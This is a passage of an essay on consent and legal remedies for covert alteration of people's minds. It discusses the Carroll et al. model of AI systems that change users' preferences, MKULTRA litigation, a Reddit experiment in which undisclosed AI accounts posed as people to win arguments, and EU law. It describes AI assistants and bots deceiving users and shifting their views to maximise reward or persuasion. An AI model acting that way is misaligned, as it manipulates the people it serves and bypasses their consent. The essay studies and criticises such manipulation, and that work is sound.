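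Prior consent of this kind can't justify Crutchfield's programme, because asking people about it would reveal it. The authorities could ask more vaguely whether people would accept unspecified secret measures for the common good, but someone who said yes might have been thinking of espionage, and could fairly deny that she had agreed to a drug that changed her children's morals. The connected adults of 2050 also can't consent on behalf of the people who voted against the machine.

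### Silence while the system runs

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that even someone who only travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we might as well say that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

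Silence sometimes expresses consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces the time of the next board meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed. Simmons thinks their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it, have a reasonable time to object, can object easily, and won't suffer serious consequences if they do.

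People can't consent to a secret system, because they don't know that there is anything to agree to. If step 6 is also true, the altered person's silence is no evidence of consent, because silence is equally likely with or without it. Continued use doesn't show consent either. Someone who writes with a biased assistant every day has shown that she finds it useful, but she might still be furious to learn that it had changed her views on fracking.

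The public God Machine comes closer to Simmons's conditions. An adult who knows what it does, and could disconnect tomorrow without losing anything important, gives some sign of acceptance by staying, provided the machine hasn't altered her willingness to disconnect. She must also understand that others will take her staying as agreement. Otherwise, it shows at most that she is content, which doesn't amount to consent. A burglar doesn't have permission to take an old radio just because he correctly predicts that the owner won't miss it.

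### Approval afterwards

Suppose the system tells Marta everything and she says she is glad. A defender might treat her answer as permission or as evidence that the change was good for her.

Marta's later approval comes too late to count as permission. If later approval could make an alteration permissible, a controller could justify any alteration by making it also cause the person to approve. Whether the system had wronged Marta would then depend on how thoroughly it had changed her. She can forgive the controllers or decide not to complain, but forgiving them presupposes that they did something wrong.

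Marta's later approval is evidence that the change benefited her only if she would have been less likely to approve of a harmful one. Suppose 80 per cent of people who benefit from a change later approve of it, compared with 20 per cent of those it harms. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of benefit. But if the system makes 95 per cent of people approve whether the change helped or harmed them, the ratio is 1 and Marta's approval is not evidence either way.

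A defender can reply that education also helps produce people's approval of it. Most adults are glad somebody made them learn to read, and they judge their schooling by standards they partly acquired at school. If we ignored people's approval of an influence whenever that influence had helped produce it, we could never say that education had done anyone good.

However, adults often reject what their teachers and parents taught them. Many people leave the religion they grew up with, so when others keep it after hearing the arguments against it, their endorsement is informative. Good teaching makes such rejection easier. A pupil who learns how to assess historical sources can use that skill to criticise her own history textbook. A school that hid rival views and punished doubt would also produce grateful pupils, but their gratitude would be nearly as uninformative as Marta's. The comparison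 with education therefore gives us a reason to distrust indoctrination, but it doesn't justify covert alteration.

Teachers also have an excuse that the system lacks. They can't wait until a five-year-old is competent to consent to learning to read and write, because she needs those skills to become competent. Marta was an adult with a plan of her own, and the system could have asked her.

### What she would have agreed to

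Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim without her consent because they can't wake her to ask and she would almost certainly say yes. This justification, called hypothetical consent, is most convincing when asking is impossible. The controllers of a covert system usually could ask, and they have most reason to avoid asking when they expect people to refuse.

Ronald Dworkin wrote in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The fact that a person would have agreed to something may show that there were good reasons to do it to her, but she still hasn't agreed to it. Whether she would have agreed also depends on which version of her we imagine. Marta might have refused when she was packing for Norway but accepted if she had been calmer or known more about Norwegian winters. With each such improvement, the answer depends less on the actual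 Marta and more on the opinions of whoever is making the improvements.

Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The test allows some secrecy. A city can debate and approve surprise restaurant inspections without telling any restaurant when the inspector will come. The God Machine could also pass if its subjects knew and accepted the policy but never found out when the machine acted on them.

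Crutchfield's programme fails, since he thinks publicity would ruin it. But a surprise party also fails once somebody announces it, and surprise parties aren't wrong. The guest of honour wouldn't object to the policy of holding them, even though knowing about hers would spoil the effect. So it matters why publicity would defeat a policy, and Crutchfield gives reasons of two kinds. The moral hallucination problem resembles the surprise party, because knowing about the chemical weakens its effect even on someone who is happy to be given it. The trustworthiness problem is an objection to the policy itself, because people would doubt that the administrators had any right to choose their morals. If the programme has to be secret for that reason, the secrecy prevents people from making a reasonable complaint.

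If the system has already altered people to accept whatever their rulers announce, they will accept the programme when they hear about it. So the announcement has to come before the alterations, or reach people the system hasn't changed.

### Choosing which self to ask

Each form of consent depends on a different version of Marta: the one who was packing, the one who is silent, the one who is glad, or one who never existed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a mathematical account of this problem for AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction,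 it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, since that pleases her more than nagging, and so leave her content with a way of life that would once have appalled her.

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which a system chooses an action at each step and tries to maximise its total reward. The reward function, which scores each action, never changes. Carroll and colleagues allow it to change. A person can be in different cognitive states, each with its own scores for the same actions, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. Before anyone can say which course of action is best, somebody has to decide whose scores to add up:

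total score = sum, over all the steps, of the score that the chosen self gives to the action at that step

Their simplest case concerns Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now scores each time the system does this at −100, but he would score it at +100 after becoming a conspiracy theorist. The table gives the totals over three steps, with leaving him alone scored at 0.

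| Whose scores count | System influences Bob at all three steps | System leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before the first step | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | 0 |
| Bob after the last step | +300 | 0 |

The last row corresponds to retrospective endorsement. It lets the system change Bob's view freely, because his original view no longer counts once it has changed. The middle row corresponds roughly to his approval while the system runs. The system loses 100 at the first step, while Bob still minds, and then gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues think that training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time optimises for something like this total. They compare a standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, to the last row.

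The first row corresponds to prior consent. It protects Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist, but if he already were one, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot serves the preferences he had when he started. If he approved of his unhealthy habits of thought at that time, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he was about to question them. Derek, whom they adapt from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him working as one, although he has come to hate the life.

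A system could instead use the preferences Bob would have developed if it had done nothing. That avoids rewarding it for winning him over, but it gives no credit for helping him see something he would never have seen alone. It could also use the preferences of an ideal Bob, which is a form of hypothetical consent, but then somebody must decide what an ideal Bob is like. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the numbers which preferences to use. If we keep every score in Bob's case but change the story, so that he starts out refusing to hear anything against smoking and ends up grateful that he quit, the influence can seem welcome.

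The paper's most cautious proposal lets a system influence someone only if every self she could become thinks the result is at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Under this rule, nobody has to decide which Marta is the real one. The Marta who was packing opposes the change, so the system must leave her alone. The drawback is that a single possible self who objects can block almost any influence. In Bob's case, the system is only permitted to do nothing, and the same would be true in the version about smoking.

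Agreement among all of a person's possible selves isn't consent. Every possible Marta might like sleeping better and still be angry that somebody had secretly drugged her. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with and without the system, so a lecture and a covert alteration with the same effect count equally as influence. They acknowledge that their model can't explicitly represent preferences about how one's own preferences change, such as a standing aversion to secret interference.

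The model is better suited to working out which self judges best than whose permission the system needs. Charlie's earlier self judges badly, and a good therapist would hope to change his mind. A patient who refuses an operation that would cure her can also judge badly, but her surgeon is still not allowed to wait until she is asleep and then operate. The Marta who was packing may have been wrong about Norway, but she was the only one the system could have asked before it influenced the answer.

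## Complaint and remedy for people who do not know

The system took away Marta's wish to emigrate without asking her. If she finds out and minds, she may want someone to investigate, stop the system from doing it again, or compensate her for the career she didn't have in Norway. Courts and regulators usually wait for the injured person to come to them. That is reasonable when a car breaks a cyclist's leg, because she knows she was hit, has the car's number plate, and can show the injury on an X-ray.

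Marta may lack any part of this knowledge. She might never notice the change, or she might notice it and think she had just lost her nerve. She might know that something changed her but not which company or agency was behind it. She might know all about the system and still be unable to show that it changed her, and not just her neighbours.

### Drugged by the CIA

MKULTRA was a secret programme in which the CIA studied drugs and other ways of controlling behaviour. The agency's director told senators that it ran from 1953 to 1964, although Meier (2025), in *Mind Control*, says it ended in 1973. In some of the tests, agents gave people LSD without their knowledge. Many of these people must have noticed that something was badly wrong with them, so the alteration was not fully covert, but they didn't know the cause.

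The CIA kept few records of the tests and destroyed most of those in January 1973. The public learned of the programme in 1975, from a presidential commission and a Senate committee. Two years later, a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven boxes of financial papers, which had survived because the budget section stored them separately. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the published record of the hearing that followed, reports that the papers covered 149 subprojects, at least six of which involved tests on unwitting people. The papers named 185 researchers and 80 institutions, but none of the people the agents had drugged. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Kronisch v. United States* (1998), the CIA eventually identified sixteen unwitting subjects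 in the United States and none abroad.

The public therefore learned from the disclosures what the CIA had done, but hardly anyone learned that they had been a subject. Everyone else had to search their memories for a strange evening in the 1950s that the CIA might have caused.

Frank Olson, an Army scientist, unknowingly took LSD at a meeting that the CIA had called in November 1953, and about a week later he fell to his death from a New York hotel window. White House papers, including a draft memorandum by the lawyer Roderick Hills, record that no official gave his family the full details until the commission reported in 1975. President Gerald Ford apologised to them that July, as the ABA Journal's *Nov. 28, 1953* recounts. Government lawyers thought that the law on compensation for federal employees barred a suit against the United States, so Congress paid the family directly. The U.S.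 Congress' *Private Law 94-126* (1976) granted four relatives $187,500 each on condition that they gave up all claims arising from the death. On signing it, Ford (1976) said his administration would support raising the total from $750,000 to $1.25 million.

Olson's sons later came to believe that the CIA had murdered him, and they sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Olson v. U.S*, 2013). The judge dismissed the suit, citing the time limit and the family's earlier settlement among other reasons, according to the Associated Press' *Suit over scientist's mysterious death dismissed*. The family had settled based on one account of the death, but the settlement also covered the account they later believed. People who accept compensation before they know what happened to them risk settling claims they don't yet know they have.

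Wayne Ritchie's case is closer to Marta's, because he had an ordinary explanation for what he did. He was a deputy US marshal in San Francisco who left an office Christmas party in 1957 and tried to rob a bar. He pleaded guilty. Fox News' *Court Tosses Ex-Marshal's Claim CIA Drugged Him With LSD* reports his later claim that LSD had given him an overwhelming sense of worthlessness, which drove him to harm himself knowingly. In *Ritchie v. United States*, he maintained that he first suspected he had been drugged when he read a March 1999 obituary of Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who had run MKULTRA. In 1977 he had read an article about the government's research, but the court's *Memorandum & Order* notes that it didn't mention LSD.

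Ritchie then found a diary kept by George White, a narcotics agent who had tested drugs on people for the CIA. The entry for 20 December 1957 mentioned a Christmas party in the federal building's press room. This suggested that White had been nearby, but not that he had put anything in Ritchie's glass. A U.S. District Court (2005) tried the case, stopped hearing testimony partway through, and ruled for the government. The Ninth Circuit's *Ritchie v. US* (2006) upheld that ruling. After more than forty years, Ritchie suspected that White had drugged him, but he couldn't prove it.

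### Changing views on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in a real discussion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The researchers passed their accounts off as those of real people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, they first used a second AI model to guess the original poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts.

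The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the researchers' AI-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had raised the possibility that an AI was writing them.

After the experiment ended, the researchers told the forum's moderators, who complained to the university and informed users in April 2025. Many users were furious, which showed that the quiet of the previous months had not meant acceptance. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

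These users were far better placed than the victims of MKULTRA. The moderators identified accounts that the researchers had used, so a user could check whether she had argued with one. If she had given it a delta, the forum also had a dated record of her change of mind. That record doesn't show whether the change was bad for her, because a liar can make a sound argument and she may want to keep her new opinion after reconsidering it. People who changed their minds after reading the comments without replying left no record.

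Both cases also depended on someone choosing to disclose or failing to destroy the evidence. The law has several ways to help people who can't count on either.

### Time limits that start at discovery

In the United States, people normally have two years to bring an injury claim against the federal government. When the government has concealed what it did, courts can count the two years from when the person discovered the injury and its cause, or would have discovered them with reasonable diligence. Otherwise, every claim over drugging in the 1950s would have expired before the public had heard of MKULTRA.

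The *Kronisch* case, for example, concerned Stanley Glickman, an American painter in Paris in 1952. By his account, a man with a clubfoot brought him a drink in a café, and he began to hallucinate before he had finished it. He never painted again. In 1977 his sister told him about an article on the CIA's drug tests, and he concluded that he had been one of the victims. He wrote to the CIA, a senator and the Attorney General, but didn't file a claim until December 1981.

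The Second Circuit held that this was too late for most of his case. A mere hunch doesn't start the limitations period, but it creates a duty to investigate. Glickman had a firm belief by January 1978 and then did nothing further for three years. Only the claim that Gottlieb himself had handed him the drink survived. Glickman made that connection only in April 1981, when a friend who had been reading the CIA's files asked whether any of the men in the café had a clubfoot, as Gottlieb did. The court left it to a jury to decide whether he could have worked this out sooner. It also warned that Gottlieb's lawyers would surely attack a memory that had surfaced after 29 years in answer to a suggestive question.

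So the time limit for suing can start at different times for different claims, depending on which fact each claim requires. Disputes about this can take up a whole trial. In *Scott v. Casey* (1983), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held a trial solely to decide whether claims over MKULTRA tests in an Atlanta prison had been filed too late.

The discovery rule keeps a person from losing her claim because she didn't know about the harm or who caused it, but it doesn't give her that knowledge. It is also awkward for someone like Marta, whose suspicion may grow gradually. If she does nothing about an old diary because she thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the system altered her, a court may later decide that she should have investigated after reading it.

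It helps even less if the system has removed her objection. A Justice Department brief quotes an appeals court that thought an exception to the normal time limit for claimants with mental impairments, even if one existed, wouldn't apply where the disability "at most erodes or impairs a plaintiff's desire to proceed". Marta could know exactly what happened but let her two-year limit pass because the system had removed her wish to sue. A lawyer could argue that nobody should profit from a reluctance they caused, but only if Marta wanted to hire one.

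### Presuming what she cannot prove

Someone who finds out in time still has to show what the influence did to her. For gifts and contracts, English law eases this burden through the doctrine of undue influence. If one person placed trust and confidence in another, and the transaction calls for an explanation, the court can presume that the stronger party abused that trust. The stronger party must then show that the other person acted freely, for example because she had independent advice. The House of Lords set out this approach in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001).

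The presumption of undue influence lets a court infer, without direct proof, that one person's influence led another to make a gift. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, promised to obey its superior, and given it most of her property. The Court of Appeal accepted that the gifts were open to challenge, without requiring her to show that the superior had pressed her to make them. But she had left the sisterhood in 1879 and didn't sue until 1885, and the majority decided that she had waited too long.

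To use this doctrine, a person must know of a transaction that looks odd and a relationship that might explain it. Marta has neither, because she gave the system nothing and may never have heard of it. The remedy wouldn't fit her either, since it is the return of property, and a court can't order anyone to give back her wish to live in Norway.

If a party destroys documents that it had a duty to keep, courts can also let a jury infer that they would have hurt its case. The Second Circuit allowed this inference over the MKULTRA files because people seldom destroy evidence that helps them, the threat of the inference discourages others from doing it, and the loss would otherwise harm the victim. But the victim must produce some other evidence that the files would have mattered. The judges thought Glickman had "barely enough" and said they were sceptical of his story. The Ninth Circuit rejected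 Ritchie's argument for such an inference.

When records have been destroyed, the inference lets a jury guess what they would have shown about the author or the effect. It does not help if the records were never written. In 1963 the CIA's own inspector found that normal practice was to keep no records of how test programmes were planned and approved.

### Finding out on her behalf

Legislators can deal with that problem by requiring records. Under Article 39 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, including who paid for each one and whom it was aimed at, until a year after the advertisement last appeared. A woman who wonders why she no longer likes a political party could use the archive to find out who had been paying to reach people like her. Such an archive doesn't cover influence that isn't advertising,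 so it would not have included the Reddit comments.

Article 40 of the same law gives approved researchers access to internal data from very large platforms so that they can study risks to society. With enough data, they can compare groups to learn about the harm and its effect on the population, though seldom its effect on any one person. A platform's logs can help more than its users' memories, because researchers may find in them that the system randomly treated two similar people differently. But researchers can only ask for data that a platform holds, and they must first think of a risk worth studying.

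Under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, national authorities can open investigations without waiting for a complaint. They can also obtain products under a cover identity and take them apart to see how they work. For example, an official could sign up for a writing assistant as two different customers and compare what it suggests to each. Victims first need to know that something is happening, and such tests can reveal it. But officials choose what to investigate, and they are less likely to investigate products whose users seem content.

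Somebody must also bring the case. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice. They don't need a request from an individual, or proof that any particular consumer lost anything. An organisation that knows about a manipulative system could therefore get it switched off for everyone in Marta's city without identifying anyone whose mind it had changed. Compensation is harder, because the court must find out whom to pay.

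### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a practice close to covert alteration. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has several elements and applies only when all of them are present.

**Technique.** The AI system must use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. An image shown too briefly for anyone to see would be subliminal. Manipulative techniques needn't be hidden, since the Act's preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.

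The system must materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have the objective of doing so. Because either is enough, an authority doesn't have to prove that the company intended the distortion if it occurred.

The system must cause the distortion by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and this must lead them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

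The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, **significant harm** to the person or to others. The preamble mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and includes harm that accumulates over time.

No element of the ban requires the victim to know about the manipulation. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which don't bind the courts, the European Commission accepts that a system can be manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, for instance if it picked up manipulative techniques in training. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people able to judge for themselves. When assessing harm, it considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone.

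The Reddit experiment shows how hard it is to meet all the conditions together. The technique was plainly deceptive, because a language model posed as a trauma counsellor. The comments were meant to change people's views, and the people who awarded deltas made a decision they might not otherwise have made. But it would be hard to argue that changing one's mind in an online debate causes significant harm, except perhaps to someone who had confided in a supposed fellow victim of rape. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, although it is debatable whether this would cover commercial language models that researchers used on the public.

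The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The right of any person to complain to a market surveillance authority began to apply only on 2 August 2026, as did the provision that brings the AI Act under the Representative Actions Directive. As of October 2026, there has been little time for cases that would show how authorities interpret the four elements.

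Fines go to public funds, and the Act gives victims no right to damages. They have to sue under national law, where they face the same problem of proof that defeated Ritchie. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did.

### A slow change with no decision in it

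Suppose a writing assistant moves a million people's opinions about immigration by half a point on a five-point scale over three years. None of them can point to a moment when they decided anything. It isn't clear that Article 5(1)(a) covers this.

The Act's preamble partly helps because it allows for harm that accumulates, so an authority could add up many small effects. But the Act still requires a decision that people wouldn't otherwise have taken, and coming to believe something is not normally a decision. A defender of a broader reading can point out that a system needs only the *objective* of distorting behaviour, so an authority shouldn't have to wait for the distortion to succeed. Even then, the system must aim at behaviour and decisions, and the makers of the assistant might aim only at opinions.

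Beliefs usually lead to decisions eventually, and these can include decisions to do nothing. EU consumer law expressly counts choosing not to act as a decision, and the Commission draws on consumer law in its guidelines. Marta's slow loss of interest in Norway would then matter when she let her application deadline pass. Since the ban also protects groups, an authority might not have to identify her, and comparing users with non-users might be enough.

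Article 5's ban would still require significant harm. Marta is content, and her salary at home may be only a little lower. Among the million users, the most likely decision is a vote, and a changed vote isn't obviously a physical, psychological or financial injury to the voter. On the most natural reading, a gradual change of belief falls outside the ban until it leads to a decision, and often even then. Covert alteration that changes people without harming them is therefore mostly lawful under Article 5.

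### A right to mental integrity

Some legal scholars think the law should protect the mind more directly. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) imagine an intruder who creeps into your room while you sleep and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile salt water, which has no noticeable effect. He has still wronged you, and the law in many countries would treat this as a wrong, because people have a right against significant bodily interference without their consent. A right to mental integrity would give the mind similar protection.

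Such a right is attractive in cases of covert alteration because it could apply without proof of harm. Marta wouldn't have to show that she would have been happier in Bergen, just as the sleeper doesn't have to show that the salt water made him ill. That would remove the obstacle she faces under Article 5(1)(a), but she would still have to discover the interference and who was responsible for it.

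Douglas and Forsberg use two cases to support the idea of a duty not to interfere with people's minds. A barista thinks a customer looks sad and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. Another barista does the same with an asthma drug for a customer who looks wheezy. The two drugs interfere with the body about equally, yet the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a different way. Such a duty would explain this. Douglas and Forsberg don't claim that the case for a legal right succeeds overall. They also point out that states might have good reasons to ban mental interference even if nobody had such a right.

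The law already contains something similar. Article 3(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". The lawyer Susie Alegre argues that the established right to freedom of thought includes a right not to have one's thoughts manipulated. Douglas and Forsberg expect "immense difficulties" in saying what such rights forbid. Waving a hand near someone's arm can make the hairs move without violating their bodily integrity, so presumably some effects on the mind are also too small to count. The means matter too, since a good argument can completely change a person's mind without wronging them. Douglas and Forsberg leave open how large an effect must be and which means are forbidden.

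Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, defines mental integrity broadly as a person's mastery of his mental states and brain data, so that nobody can read, spread or alter them without his consent in order to condition him in any way. Critics reply that nobody has such mastery, because thoughts occur to us without our choosing them and other people alter our mental states whenever they speak to us. A parent who tells her son that he is a disappointment may do him more lasting damage than an electrode would, but few people want courts to hear such cases.

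Limiting the right to interventions that bypass a person's reasoning and tend to make her thoughts or feelings seem foreign to her would make it much clearer, but it would exclude the people this argument is about. A patient whose brain implant gives her moods she doesn't recognise would have a claim, but Marta wouldn't, because her wish to stay feels entirely her own. A system could therefore avoid liability by altering people so thoroughly that the changes feel like their own.

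*Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* (Carter, 2020) has a condition that fits Marta's case better. Someone violates a person's right against manipulation if, by bypassing her faculties, he either gives her an attitude she can't easily get rid of or removes or blocks an attitude that was properly hers. Her feelings about the result don't matter. Marta might be able to shake off her new wish to stay if she tried, so the first part might not apply. But the system also erased her wish to leave, which is enough under the second part. Carter presents these conditions only as sufficient, so other kinds of manipulation may violate the right too.

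Some borderline cases would remain unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether an autocomplete suggestion bypasses a writer's faculties when she reads, considers and accepts it. Judges could settle such cases one at a time, as they do with bodily integrity, but only if somebody brings them to court.

### Devices that raise the alarm

Equipment might be able to alert people when someone is altering their minds without their knowledge. Lavazza proposes that neural prostheses, devices that record or stimulate the brain, should be able to detect, signal and stop any unauthorised reading, alteration or spreading of brain data. He would extend the requirement to every connected system that decodes brain activity. He also suggests access keys that only the patient or her legal representative controls, and an independent authority that could hold the codes and make any exceptional use harder.

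Such an alarm would let people know at the time that something had happened, which is usually the hardest thing to find out. Ritchie would have had his evidence in 1957. The alarm could also record where the command came from, and so point to its author.

An alarm has to be very accurate to be useful, because tampering would presumably be rare. Suppose a million people have implants and someone tampers with 100 of the implants in a year. If the alarm catches 99 per cent of these cases and goes off wrongly for 1 per cent of everyone else, it will sound for 99 victims and about 10,000 other people. Most wearers would learn to ignore it. If the alarm could also stop an intervention, false alarms would be more harmful, because one could switch off the treatment of someone with epilepsy.

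An alarm that responds only to "unauthorised" alterations would also miss some that people would object to. Lavazza discusses implants that treat depression by detecting its signs in the brain and adjusting their own stimulation. In an example he bases on a real case, a patient goes to a close friend's funeral and finds that she isn't really sad, because her implant has registered her grief as a worsening of her illness and counteracted it. She had agreed to the treatment, so no alarm would sound, although she would have objected to this use of it. A manufacturer that wanted to alter people's moods for its own purposes could likewise avoid setting off the alarm by writing broad permission into the contract.

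The alarm should also reach the wearer's doctor or an outside authority, in case an intruder has made her not care about it. But a useful warning, like an outsider's record of alterations, would reveal some of what is in her mind, which Lavazza wants to keep private.
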